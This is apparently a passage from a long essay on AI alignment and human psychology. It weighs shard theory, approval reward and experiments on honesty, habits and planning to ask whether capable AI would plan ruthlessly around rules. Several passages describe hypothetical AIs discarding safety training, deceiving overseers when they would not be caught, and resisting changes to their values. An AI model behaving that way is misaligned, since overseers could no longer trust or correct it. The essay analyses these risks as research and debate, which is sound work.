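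He also doubted that a strong value would necessarily survive reflection. Most people could not kill a hundred thousand others one by one, yet people can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices this inconsistency might decide to care about distant strangers as much as the people in front of her, or to care less about both. Someone else may loudly enjoy mocking a rival group while feeling faintly uneasy about it, and on reflection may side with the unease.

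Turner replied that the AI could have the other goals as well as valuing diamonds, and that a strong diamond shard would weigh against any future without diamonds. An AI can also compromise between goals that merely compete for resources. For example, an AI that wants both diamonds and staples could make each from a different kind of comet. Turner agreed that reflection can remove a value, but expected this mainly when the value directly conflicts with other strong values that are active during reflection. Enjoying mocking rivals conflicts with kindness in this way, but wanting diamonds does not conflict with wanting staples.

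Much of the disagreement between Soares and Turner comes from their different standards. Soares was considering an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, for which any error in its idea of a diamond could be ruinous. Turner wanted an AI that makes many diamonds, and thought a pure maximiser was the wrong goal. His reply works if the AI has a strong diamond shard when its values settle, and Soares's objection is largely that it might not. Turner lists how to ensure that it does among his open questions. He also asks what would happen to a value such as being near diamonds if an AI that believed it was a robot discovered that it was running on a server farm.

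Readers of the exchange proposed childbearing as a human test case. One asked whether people would stop having children as they became more intelligent and powerful, merely because evolution had given them a mixture of drives. Another answered that better-educated and richer people already tend to have fewer children, and that a birth rate below replacement eventually leads to no descendants. The reply was that most people in rich countries still don't forgo having children to pursue their own education.

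Both sides can use this evidence because they are asking different questions. Human drives produce what evolution selected for less reliably now that technology gives people other ways to satisfy them, as Soares would predict. But a woman who wants a child usually still wants one after she learns about contraception, and uses it to decide when to have one. That fits Turner's claim, which is about what people value, not what produced those values.

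### Urges and endorsed values

Another reader accepted much of shard theory but still expected many shards to lose their influence. The reader feels an urge to eat ice cream on seeing it, but doesn't believe eating ice cream is morally valuable, and treats the urge as an arbitrary fact to plan around. An AI might regard its safety training in the same way. The shards most closely connected with planning, perhaps those for science or for gaining power, would determine which others the AI kept.

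This objection is harder to answer than the one about imperfect values, because it applies even when the shard works perfectly. If Marta decides that her aversion to stealing is only a leftover from childhood scolding, she may treat it as an obstacle and have a drink to dull it before she opens the till. A defender of shard theory replied that developers can train reflection like behavior in any other situation. They could prompt an AI to think about its values and reward it for concluding that it wants more diamonds. The defender admitted that nobody knows how active a value learned in mazes would be during such thinking. An AI might also learn to state the right conclusion without being guided by it.

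Pope's account suggests why an aversion to stealing usually fares better in people than a taste for ice cream. When interviewer Daniel Filan pointed out that many ideas come to mind only because they are familiar or easy, Pope answered that values differ partly because they are socially endorsed. People tell one another which preferences they ought to have, and come to want to keep some of their own. Someone might happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than another, but not one that made her a worse person. Marta would probably feel the same about a pill that removed her aversion. To protect an AI's values in this way, developers would have to train its attitude to those values as well as the values themselves.

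Even a value that someone endorses can change as they try to make sense of it. *Value systematization* describes a process much like Ruthenis's value compilation and compares it to grokking, in which a neural network seems to stop improving, then suddenly generalises much better after further training. The comparison is suggestive, but researchers have studied grokking as a change in how networks solve tasks, and a network can find a simpler solution to a task without its goals changing.

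### Planning as a social habit

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum questions Turner's assumption, shared by Yudkowsky and Ruthenis, that a mind develops some general ability to plan, regardless of what then controls that ability. The writer thinks that humans have no such ability for long-term matters, only a collection of separate behaviours, learned from other people, that look like planning.

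The writer's main example is ordering a cake a week before eating it, which Byrnes had explained as the brain using its model of the world to foresee the cake. The writer likes cake but had never thought of ordering it a week ahead, and suspects that people who do so learned it from others. A school-leaver looks at universities because that is what people her age do. Company founders set goals and work towards them because that is expected of them. Such practices last in a culture because the people who follow them tend to succeed and others copy them, so the behaviour looks purposeful even if nobody has worked out its results.

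The essay also points out that the pleasure of eating the cake comes a week after the order, which makes it hard for the brain to learn from reward that ordering was a good idea. But people don't have to learn this from reward. Someone who knows what a bakery is can infer that an order will produce a cake, which is what a model-based chooser does. The essay raises the question of where that knowledge came from. It may well have come from other people, which would make it social, but using it to work out what an order will lead to is still planning.

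The rest of the evidence is introspection, which is weak support for such a general claim. If the claim is true, it weakens the second step of the argument from human planning, which is that people reach goals by routes no heuristic contains. Carlsmith's "repurposable" engine would be a stock of borrowed routines, and people would do badly in situations where their culture had none. The writer therefore sees less reason to fear that training will give an AI a hidden, general drive to plan. But a language model learns from an enormous record of human culture, including advice on strategy, negotiation and getting around rules. It could combine those routines into a harmful plan even without a general planner.

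### Values learned through language

Beren Millidge also gives culture a large role, but keeps a place for planning. In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Millidge proposes that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language, such as justice or loyalty, and that these are only loosely connected to innate drives like hunger. The account is speculative, and Millidge expects parts of it to be wrong. It involves three systems:

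- a model of the world, which learns the concepts by predicting what people say and do;
- a reward system, which attaches good or bad feelings to them;
- habits of thought, which put them into practice and can persist after a person has changed her mind.

When hunger or danger is pressing, rewards guide people's choices directly. In a comfortable life such rewards are rare, and people instead ask what they should do. Their model of the world then produces plans that fit the word "should", much as a language model continues a prompt. This supports Pope's view that values affect which plans come to mind. Millidge sees explicit step-by-step planning as a slow skill that the brain has to learn.

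Learned values need not be consistent. Nothing in the brain forces the three systems to agree, so people hold contradictory values, act against the ones they profess and change them after a conversation. Millidge also thinks that good and bad feelings spread between concepts that people often encounter together. Someone who supports one of a political party's policies may come to like an unrelated one because she keeps hearing about both from the same people. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way.

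For the argument from human planning, this means that a person can plan well without a fixed goal, but it doesn't settle whether she would remain without one. Millidge notes that more intelligent people tend to rely more on explicit reasoning, and that many people say they would like to act less on habit and more on plans. Both observations give some support to Ruthenis's prediction.

It also weakens the protection that shard theory offers. Turner's agent guards its values by foreseeing what would change them, but a person seldom foresees the effect of things she hears every day. If a colleague keeps telling Marta that the owner robs his staff, taking money from the till may gradually come to feel fair to her. She would then have no temptation to guard against, and she would plan to act on the new feeling as readily as she had on the old one.

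## The view that social motives restrain human planning

Marta learned her aversion to stealing from years of scolding, guilt and praise. But her parents could scold her only for the thefts they discovered, so the scoldings could have taught her "do not get caught" just as well as "never steal". Someone who had learned only to avoid getting caught would sit in the café on Thursday night and work out how carefully the owner counts the till. Most people can plan this way but seldom do, and alignment writers disagree about why.

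### The child and the cookie

Alexander and Yudkowsky discuss a small child whose parents punish her for trying to steal a cookie. Alexander suggests that her brain tries out two rules, "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught". She is five and bad at hiding things, so her parents catch her even when she thinks they won't, and "never steal" works better. By the time she could steal safely, she has stopped testing the rule. Alexander calls never stealing a local maximum, an option that is better than every option close to it, so someone who searches in small steps never leaves it.

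Suppose, for example, that a cookie is worth 1 to a five-year-old, a punishment is worth −5, and her parents catch her 80% of the time when she steals one. Stealing is then worth 1 − 0.8 × 5 = −3 on average. At twenty-five she would be caught only 5% of the time, so stealing would be worth 0.75. But a stored value changes only after someone takes the action, so if she never steals, her stored value for stealing stays at −3.

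This explains habitual honesty better than honesty that comes from planning. A model-based chooser can learn that the odds have changed without stealing anything, just as the commuter can learn that the bridge is closed without driving to it. An adult can see that nobody is watching the till, so something else must stop her from stealing.

Yudkowsky thinks Alexander's story could be true of an arbitrary rule, as when a child learns never to press a red button and never discovers that the button is harmless if she also presses a blue one. He doesn't believe it about stealing, because he thinks evolution equipped people to learn about cheating and punishment in particular ways. He compares this to an animal that grows a thicker coat in cold weather. The cold triggers the growth, but most of the information about how to grow the coat is in the animal, and another species in the same cold might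 not grow one. Punishment would likewise produce morality only in a creature with the right parts.

Yudkowsky offers two pieces of evidence. The first is that the Soviet Union tried to raise a new kind of human being and failed. The second comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which cards to turn over to test a rule. Most people choose wrongly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but they do much better when the task is to catch cheats, as with the rule that anyone drinking beer must be an adult. Yudkowsky himself calls the Soviet example a facile answer, and the puzzle shows that people are good at spotting other people's cheating, a skill a thief could also have. Both examples count against the idea that upbringing can make anything of a child, but neither shows that people have an innate aversion to cheating when they could get away with it.

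Yudkowsky suggests how such an aversion could have evolved. Evolution mostly gives animals local instincts, such as a dislike of rotten food, because these are easier to build than the ability to reason about how to have more offspring. A moral instinct with no exception for when a person won't get caught would be another local instinct. He thinks people may have an imperfect version of this exception, which shows when children test what they can get away with. He also estimates that the genome has room for only about 7.5 megabytes of instructions for wiring the brain, so the instincts have to be simple additions to existing machinery. For example, people predict others partly by imagining themselves in their place. If they feel some of what they imagine, they wince when someone else drops a rock on his foot.

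### A reward for imagined approval

Steven Byrnes proposes a more specific mechanism in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025). He describes the brain as learning from an innate reward function, in which pain is bad, eating when hungry is good, and dozens of other things also have values. One part of this function, which he calls approval reward, makes a person feel good when someone she cares about seems pleased with her, and bad when that person seems displeased.

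The feeling is strongest when two people are paying attention to each other, but it also occurs when one of them only imagines the other's reaction. If Marta pictures her mother watching her open the till, she feels bad, even though her mother will never know. Byrnes thinks most people have such feelings thousands of times a day. He traces them to a few groups of cells that he hypothesizes exist in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain.

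Approval reward would explain why the child learns "never steal". Her parents can punish only the thefts they discover, but she can imagine disapproval for any theft. If imagining it lowers her reward by 2 each time, then a theft that would have earned her 0.75 as an adult now has an expected reward of −1.25. Planning doesn't remove this penalty, because she has to imagine the theft in order to plan it.

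Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. He expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following the rule, and to deceive her when that works better than obeying. Like the button, nearly all reward functions in AI research respond to what a system does and what happens as a result, whereas approval reward also responds to what a person is thinking.

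Philosophers have made a related argument about culture. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that, from early in human history, approval and disapproval passed on norms by acting as reward and punishment. By a norm it means only a regularity in behaviour. This fits Byrnes's view that approval strongly shapes what people learn, but approval from people who are present could pass on norms even if imagining approval brought no reward.

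Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain why people distinguish their urges from the desires they endorse. The reader who planned around an urge for ice cream drew this distinction. According to Byrnes, people mostly endorse the desires that would impress their friends and idols if those people could read their minds. Marta would refuse a pill that removed her aversion to stealing because she would be ashamed to want it. People are also fairly relaxed about their goals changing over the years, since their friends tend to admire growth. A planner without approval reward would judge each desire by its consequences, so it would have the reason to resist modification that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

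### Why the first step of a plan feels good

Approval reward would also affect which long plans people make. Byrnes considers someone who is saving money to buy a car in three months. He thinks saving is usually rewarding from the first week, because she is proud of it and tells her friends how it is going, or imagines telling them. This pleasure outweighs the annoyance of staying in, so she is not accepting something unpleasant now for the sake of a later reward. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor is also rewarded now, because people admire him for the plan. No past reward for being a doctor can be driving him, since he has never been one.

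A plan that nobody would admire lacks this early reward, so few people begin one, and others are suspicious of those who do. Byrnes's example is earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary to charity. He says that most people who hear of it assume the donor is lying and really wants the money and status, because they look for an immediate reward and the job's perks are the obvious one. Earning to give has become more common over the past decade, and Byrnes attributes this to the growth of a community that admires it. He sees the same suspicion in films, where villains make ingenious plans while heroes drop everything to help the friend in front of them.

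This view would explain much of the gap between what people can plan and what they do plan. The commuter could buy a work vest and walk past the guard on the bridge. She may do it if her friends would think it hilarious, but if they would think it pathetic, the plan feels bad as soon as she imagines buying the vest, and she may never estimate the fine.

One reader objected that a concept which explains saving for a car can explain almost anything, and asked what it predicts that other accounts don't. Another suggested that the saver simply enjoys making progress towards a goal. Byrnes agreed that other drives can support long plans. For example, a hungry person may drive an hour to buy food even though he is embarrassed about it.

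The two explanations make different predictions. If saving feels good because of approval, people should find it harder to save for something their friends would mock than for something equally desirable that their friends would admire. If progress alone makes saving feel good, their friends' opinion should make little difference. Byrnes does not compare such cases, and his examples fit both explanations.

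Byrnes also says that approval reward affects what people want more than how capable they are of getting it, and he still credits planning by results with most of what humans have achieved in science and technology. His account therefore does not undermine the second step of the argument from human planning, that people reach goals by routes no heuristic contains. It bears on the third step, because it gives a reason why so few of those routes get around rules.

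### People who keep rules for their own sake

Byrnes thinks whole societies depend on this restraint. He asks the reader to imagine designing institutions on the assumption that anyone might be a thief. Every safeguard would need people to run it, and those people would need watching too. A homeowner with an alarm would have to wonder whether to trust the company that installed it, and then whether to trust whoever vouched for the company. Soldiers could agree among themselves to stop paying tax, and officials who count votes could sell the result.

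He argues that real societies escape this because about 99% of people take pride in following norms and in punishing those who break them. To see why the share matters, suppose a theft of public money succeeds only if three officials, chosen at random, are all corrupt. If 1% of officials are corrupt, that happens once in a million cases. If half are, it happens once in eight, and if all are, the check never prevents the theft. Corrupt officials seek one another out, so the real odds are worse, but an honest majority still makes checks far more effective.

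Byrnes's main evidence is that outsiders cannot turn a corrupt country into Switzerland by giving it a good constitution. This shows that laws need support from norms. But people in corrupt countries presumably have approval reward too, so having it cannot explain how they differ from the Swiss. Byrnes allows for this, since he says people will proudly adopt almost any norm. An official whose relatives expect him to find jobs for his cousins may feel proud when he does and ashamed when he refuses.

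Approval reward therefore restrains people from doing what those around them condemn, which may differ from what is harmful. Byrnes points out that most people through history accepted slavery and massacres. Approval reward can also stop people from doing good. One reader mentioned Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century doctor whose colleagues ridiculed him for showing that hand-washing saved mothers from deadly infections.

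### How many people are restrained

Byrnes gives no source for his figure of 99%. He seems to reach it by subtracting sociopaths, whom he puts at about 1% of the population. In a 2026 discussion of his views, a commenter put sociopaths at about 10%, also without a source, and suggested that experience with people should make anyone doubt that minds are nice by default.

Researchers usually measure psychopathy, a set of traits that includes callousness, lack of guilt and impulsive behaviour. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García et al., 2021) combined studies of more than 11,000 adults and estimated that 4.5% had psychopathy. The estimate was 1.2%, close to Byrnes's, when psychopathy was measured with the clinical checklist that most specialists treat as the standard. Psychopathic traits vary by degree, so each of these figures depends on where researchers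 set the cutoff.

People who are far from psychopathic can also break rules when nobody is looking. In Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi's *Lies in Disguise* (2013), people rolled a die in private and reported the result. Reporting a one to five paid that number of Swiss francs, and reporting a six paid nothing. If everyone had been honest, about 17% would have reported a six, but only 6.4% did. Nobody gains by falsely claiming a six, so these people were presumably honest. Since about a sixth of honest people would roll a six, about 39% of all participants were honest. Roughly 20% lied as much as they could, and many of the rest lied a little, for instance by claiming a four.

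These small lies partly support Byrnes. Someone who cared only about money would claim a five every time. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) examined data from 90 experiments of this kind and concluded that people want both to be honest and to appear honest. A person who claims a four when she could safely claim a five may be imagining how the five would look, much as Byrnes would expect. But the lies also count against his argument about institutions, which needs people whose motive is strong enough to outweigh the gain from cheating. Even if almost everyone has the motive, a majority may still cheat when cheating is easy and the harm is small.

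People behave more honestly when the victim is easier to picture. In *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (2019), Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at hotels, banks and other public places in 40 countries. In the three countries where they also tried larger sums, staff contacted the owner about 46% of the time if the wallet held no money, 61% if it held about $13, and 72% if it held about $94. The researchers suggest that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves. This explanation is close to approval reward, although concern for the owner would have a similar effect.

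Norms of honesty also differ between countries. Gächter and Schulz ran the die game with students in 23 countries (*Intrinsic Honesty and the Prevalence of Rule Violations Across Societies*, 2016). Students claimed more where corruption, tax evasion and political fraud were more common. Honest people may make institutions work, as Byrnes says, but living under bad institutions may also make people less honest. Other experiments address whether stopping to think makes people more or less honest.

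Byrnes's claim that people enforce norms also has some support. In *Third-Party Punishment and Social Norms* (2004), Fehr and Fischbacher let observers pay to punish a player who had shared money unfairly with someone else. Almost two-thirds did so, though they gained nothing by it. That share is high for people paying on a stranger's behalf, but it is well below 99%.

Psychopathy is a more direct test because psychopathic people have weak social feelings. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) reviewed studies of moral judgement in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* and found that psychopathic people's judgements differed only slightly from other people's. This fits Byrnes's view that someone can understand norms without being moved by them.

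Psychopathic people are poor models of a ruthless planner, however. The standard checklist for psychopathy includes impulsiveness and a lack of realistic long-term goals. Byrnes attributes sociopaths' impulsiveness to unusually low physical arousal, which makes them bored and eager for thrills. If pride carries people through long plans, a lack of it could also explain why they plan badly. Byrnes warns against drawing larger lessons from their impulsiveness, and the same caution should apply to using them as a preview of an AI without approval reward.

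### Planners without the motive

If people refrain from planning ways around rules because of approval reward, their restraint is not evidence of how a planner without that reward would behave. But a model that learns by imitating people might acquire a similar reward.

Byrnes expects AI systems built mainly on reinforcement learning to lack the social motive unless programmers put it in, which nobody yet knows how to do. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) (2026), he argues that algorithms that search for the best way to reach an objective will turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", the lesson Alexander's child did not learn.

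Language models differ because their developers first train them to predict human writing. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes calls this imitation the trick that makes it easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from them. He accepts that they behave to some extent as if they had approval reward. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down as models become more powerful. Byrnes takes neither side because he doesn't expect language models ever to reach general intelligence. To him, arguing about how a generally intelligent language model would behave is like arguing about a square circle, though he adds that he may be wrong.

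Several readers challenged Byrnes during 2026. One said that his theory treats the only available evidence as an anomaly, since humans are the only known example of human-level general intelligence and are deeply social. Another objection was that an AI able to manipulate people would need a fine understanding of their feelings, which in humans comes mixed with empathy. Byrnes answered that people separate the two all the time. Jailers lock cells because they know that prisoners want to leave, and torturers rely on knowing what hurts. This is a strong reply to the idea that understanding guarantees kindness, but neither it nor the example of a single species shows how often an intelligent mind would be ruthless.

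Another reader suggested that a sufficiently intelligent agent might adopt something like approval reward by itself, because nobody can foresee every consequence and doing what the community approves of is therefore a sensible policy. For example, a diner who tips in a restaurant she will never revisit may one day need the waiter's help. Byrnes replied that a good planner learns why a rule of thumb works and then drops it where it doesn't. He used to wear boots whenever it snowed, but now that he knows what they are for, he sometimes leaves them at home and makes better choices as a result. An agent that was honest only because honesty usually benefited it would likewise drop honesty where it didn't.

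In the discussion of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, readers were more hopeful about what imitation could pass on. One argued that people invent new things while keeping their social instincts, so a model that imitated how people learn and invent might keep them too. Byrnes answered with the example of Joe, who spends a month learning a branch of mathematics. He says a language model can imitate Joe before or after that month, but can't imitate the process that changed him well enough to invent a new field. He expects that an AI that keeps learning without human help will need some objective test of which new ideas work, and that what it learns from that test will eventually overwhelm what it learned from people.

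A third reader thought developers could prevent this by continuing to train the model's character as it learned. People interpret new experiences through the values they already have, and often hold those values more firmly as a result. The reader gave this approach a better than even chance of producing AI systems that stay nice, but was less confident about superintelligence. The disagreement is about whether the character training could keep pace with everything else the model was learning. Neither side had evidence about a system that learns on its own for that long.

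Even an AI with approval reward would need to care about the right people's approval. One reader observed that humans don't worry about what birds think of their lunch, and an AI might come to care just as little about what humans think. Another reader replaced the person whose approval they used to imagine with a fictional character they chose. They had almost never felt proud of selfish acts before, but afterwards they did, and the deaths of people they loved barely affected them.

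## How far people can plan beyond their habits

Social motives can only restrain plans that people are able to make. The second step of the argument from human planning is that people can reach goals in ways that no heuristic covers. Carlsmith supports this claim with everyday observations, while the writer who traced cake orders to culture doubted it based on introspection. Psychologists have tested it by training people to act in a certain way and then changing what they want, and by giving people problems they have never seen before.

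### Spoiling the reward

A hungry rat may press a lever because it wants the food it earns, or because past rewards have tied the sight of the lever to the act of pressing. In the second case, the food plays no part in what the rat does now. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the two apart. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the food they had worked for, and the rest an aversion to the free food. When the rats returned to the lever, those that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

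Psychologists call this method outcome devaluation. The lever delivers no food during the final test. If it delivered the disgusting food, the rat could learn from experience to stop pressing, as the commuter learned over five evenings to stop driving to the bridge. Without that experience, the rat will press less only if it knows that pressing brings this food and considers that it no longer wants the food. A model-free chooser would fail the test because nothing bad has happened after a press, so its stored value for pressing would be as high as before.

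But Dickinson and colleagues later showed that, after extensive training, rats keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The strict definition of habit comes from experiments like these. If practice had the same effect on people, well-practised adults might seldom consider what they currently wanted.

### Trying to create habits in people

Researchers have found it surprisingly hard to show this effect in humans. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) knew of only one published success when they reviewed the field in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. In that study, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, then let them eat one of the snacks until they were tired of it. The people who trained for three days were more likely to keep pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

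De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra practice and failed each time. In one experiment, students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some practised twice with each warning signal and others 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist while the student watched, so one pedal no longer served any purpose. The students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

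Two experiments repeated Tricomi's study with more people. The groups that trained for three days pressed the keys about 8,600 and 11,400 times on average, and the one-day groups about 1,900 and 2,100 times. Everyone cut back on the snack they had eaten their fill of, and the extra practice made no detectable difference. One of the experiments ended with a fast test in which people were supposed to respond only for the snack they still wanted. They pressed about 22 times out of 27 for that snack and fewer than three times for the other.

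These failures don't show that people lack habits. People in all five experiments still responded somewhat for outcomes they no longer wanted, and a few days may be too little practice. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which an everyday habit took 66 days to form on average, and up to 254 for some people. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than others did, but not in a meeting room.

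Researchers did later produce habits through longer training, by turning the experiment into a phone game. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that people with more training adjusted less when the reward lost value. But the most engaged players were more likely to keep responding according to what they wanted, even though they had practised more and earned more rewards. So repetition alone doesn't determine whether a habit takes over.

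### Half a second to override a habit

One explanation for the failures is that people do form habits but usually override them before acting. Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation* by controlling how long people had to respond. Over four days, 22 people practised pressing one of four keys for each of four unfamiliar symbols, 4,000 times in all. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the symbols.

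When people could take their time, the old training made little difference to how quickly they learned the new arrangement. They needed about 44 attempts to master it, compared with about 40 when they had barely practised the old one. The researchers then played four evenly spaced tones and told people to press a key on the fourth. They varied when the symbol appeared, which gave people between 0 and 1.2 seconds to prepare. People who had practised for four days often pressed the old key when they had between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds, and mostly pressed the new one when they had longer.

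Hardwick and colleagues explain this by when the brain prepares each response. It prepares the habitual response at time A and replaces it with the correct one at a later time B. A person who acts between A and B presses the old key. For example, if A is 350 milliseconds and B is 550, a person who responds at 450 milliseconds will press the old key, and one who responds at 700 will press the new one.

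Another 14 people practised for 20 days and made even more of these errors under time pressure. According to the researchers' model, the habitual response was ready sooner, which left more time for people to give it by mistake. The extra practice did not significantly delay the correct response. On this account, the commuter turns towards the closed bridge because the lights change before she has thought about where she is going. People may be most likely to fall back on habit in an emergency, such as a hazard on the road, when they have the least time to think.

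Time pressure reveals habits better in some tests than in others. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, gave two groups of just under 30 people the same six days of training. One group then had to switch to a new response, as in Hardwick's experiment, and made far fewer habitual errors when they had more time. The other group learned that one reward had become worthless and that they should not respond for it. Even with less than half a second to prepare, they held back on about 83% of those trials, and extra time helped them only slightly.

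The people in this second group may also have made some errors for reasons other than habit. They could say which reward followed which signal 93% of the time at the start of training but only 79% by the end, and those who remembered less tended to make more errors. Someone who has forgotten which signal leads to the worthless reward may respond to that signal because she expects the good one. *The evaluation of devaluation* argues more generally that experimenters can mistake purposeful actions for habits if they don't make the reward unattractive enough. Wood and colleagues think the wider evidence from animals, brains and everyday behaviour still supports their view that situations trigger habits directly.

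People can override a habit within about half a second, even after thousands of repetitions. This is the important result for the argument from human planning, but habits formed in the laboratory are weaker than many everyday ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* describes a study in which people used if-then plans, such as "if I see this, I will do that", to break a response they had practised for five days. The same kind of plan didn't stop them smoking. In these experiments, the researchers also told people which key to press or which reward to ignore, so nobody had to find a new route to a goal.

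### The two-step task

*Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced a task in which model-free and model-based choosers behave differently. In each round, a player chooses left or right and then sees either a pink or a blue pair of symbols. Left leads to the pink pair 70% of the time and the blue pair 30% of the time, and right does the reverse. The player then picks one symbol from the pair and either wins money or doesn't. The chance of winning with each symbol drifts slowly, so the player has to keep learning.

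Rounds with a rare transition help distinguish the two strategies. Suppose the player goes left, unexpectedly lands on blue, and wins. A model-free chooser becomes more likely to go left again because going left was followed by a win. A model-based chooser credits the win to blue and becomes more likely to go right, because going right usually leads to blue. Similarly, a commuter who is diverted from the tunnel to a surprisingly quick ferry should head straight for the ferry next time.

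The same rule for updating stored values shows how this works. Suppose the better symbol in each pair has a stored value of 0.5, the worse one has 0.3, and the player picks the better one. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and the learning rate is 0.2. A win on blue raises that symbol's value to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. In lecture slides on the task, Daw (2016) writes the model-based value of a first choice as a weighted sum of the best option in each pair:

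value of left = 0.7 × best pink + 0.3 × best blue = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of right = 0.3 × best pink + 0.7 × best blue = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

A model-free chooser applies the update directly to the first choice. If left and right both start at 0.5, a win after going left raises left to 0.6, whichever pair came up. The four possible outcomes of going left then give these values:

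| After going left | Model-free values | Model-free choice | Model-based values | Model-based choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pink (common), win | left 0.60, right 0.50 | left | left 0.57, right 0.53 | left |
| Pink (common), no win | left 0.40, right 0.50 | right | left 0.43, right 0.47 | right |
| Blue (rare), win | left 0.60, right 0.50 | left | left 0.53, right 0.57 | right |
| Blue (rare), no win | left 0.40, right 0.50 | right | left 0.47, right 0.43 | left |

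The two choosers disagree only after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed both influences. They had expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in learning from reward, to follow only the model-free values. Instead, the activity reflected both model-free and model-based values, in about the same proportions as people's choices did, which suggests that the two are less separate in the brain than many researchers had thought.

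Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare challenged the common reading of this result, that people choose partly by planning and partly by habit, in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). When they explained the task more fully, people made mostly model-based choices, with little if any model-free influence. They also showed by simulation that someone who always plans can appear to mix the two if she misunderstands the task. For example, a player who wrongly believes that going left itself improves her luck with the symbols would go left again after a rare win, just as a model-free chooser would. In Rafei's experiment, too, a plan based on wrong information could look like a habit.

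People also had little reason to plan in the original task. Simulations in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* show that model-based choosers do no better at it than model-free ones. If planning takes effort and earns no extra money, a player who doesn't plan is being sensible, and her choices are weak evidence of how well she could plan.

Model-free choices in this task also don't seem to measure habit. De Wit and colleagues describe several studies in which people who made more model-based choices did better when a reward lost its value, while their model-free choices were unrelated to how well they did. The phone-game researchers even found that people who relied more on model-free learning were less prone to habit, though this result was exploratory.

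The task is also limited as evidence of planning, because it involves only two steps and people play it repeatedly. After enough rounds, a player could pick up the rule "switch after an unusual win" and make the right choices without simulating anything. A better test of the argument's second step would use problems that people have not had time to learn.

### Playing a game for the first time

In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave more than 1,000 people problems of this kind, using 121 two-player board games they had created. Nearly all the games were new to the players. As in noughts and crosses, players took turns placing pieces on a grid, but the size of the board, the number of pieces per turn and the way to win varied. In some games, the first player to complete a line lost.

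The researchers compared people with several computer models. The Intuitive Gamer looks only one move ahead. It scores each possible move by how far it advances the model's own line and how much it blocks the opponent's, then usually, but not always, picks a high-scoring one. The Expert Gamer looks about five moves ahead and uses a more sophisticated method to evaluate positions. Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in strong game-playing programs, explores many more continuations. The Random Gamer picks moves at random.

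In the first experiment, 238 people read the rules of a game and estimated how likely each player was to win, without playing it. The researchers then measured how much of the variation in people's estimates each model could explain:

| Model | How it chooses moves | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Random Gamer | no looking ahead | 47% |
| Intuitive Gamer | one move ahead | 81% |
| Expert Gamer | about five moves ahead | 65% |
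| Monte Carlo tree search | extensive search | 60% |

People's estimates vary too much for any model to explain more than about 82% of the variation, and the Intuitive Gamer came close to that limit. It matched people best when it simulated about six complete games per estimate. People's estimates were also reasonably accurate. In the 78 games for which the researchers could work out the result of perfect play, that result explained 62% of the variation in people's estimates.

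Another 302 people played some of the games against each other, each game only once. The Intuitive Gamer predicted their moves best in 37 of the 41 games tested, including ordinary noughts and crosses. On a typical move, it gave the square the person chose about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did, and about twice that of a random guess. People seemed to look further ahead towards the end of a game, perhaps because fewer moves remained to consider.

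These results support the second step of the argument, since people played sensibly in games for which they had no learned responses. They used general rules of thumb, such as extending their own line and blocking their opponent's, but they had to work out what each move would do under the new rules. This barely meets the definition of planning used here, because they looked only one move ahead.

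It is unclear how new the games were to the players, since Collins and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew this type of game. Someone who thinks people rely on borrowed routines could argue that the players borrowed theirs from noughts and crosses. The Intuitive Gamer also did comparatively badly on some of the games that reverse the familiar aim, so that completing a line loses. People's predictions about these games were sometimes more spread out than the Intuitive Gamer's or the Expert Gamer's, so people may have been less sure what to do when they couldn't rely on what they knew.

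### Looking further ahead when it is necessary

People can plan more deeply when a problem requires it. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, using 90 puzzles on a phone. Players had 60 seconds for each puzzle to trace a path through a grid and collect every gem without visiting any point twice. In the easiest puzzles, always going to the nearest gem worked. In others, it led to a dead end, and players had to think about up to eight gems together to find a path.

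The researchers wrote eight versions of a simple planning program, which considered between one and eight gems at a time. They compared each version with what people did before first turning back, since that part of the path reflects the initial plan. The best match was usually the version that looked just far enough ahead to solve the puzzle in question. If people always planned to the same depth, the same version should have matched them best on every puzzle.

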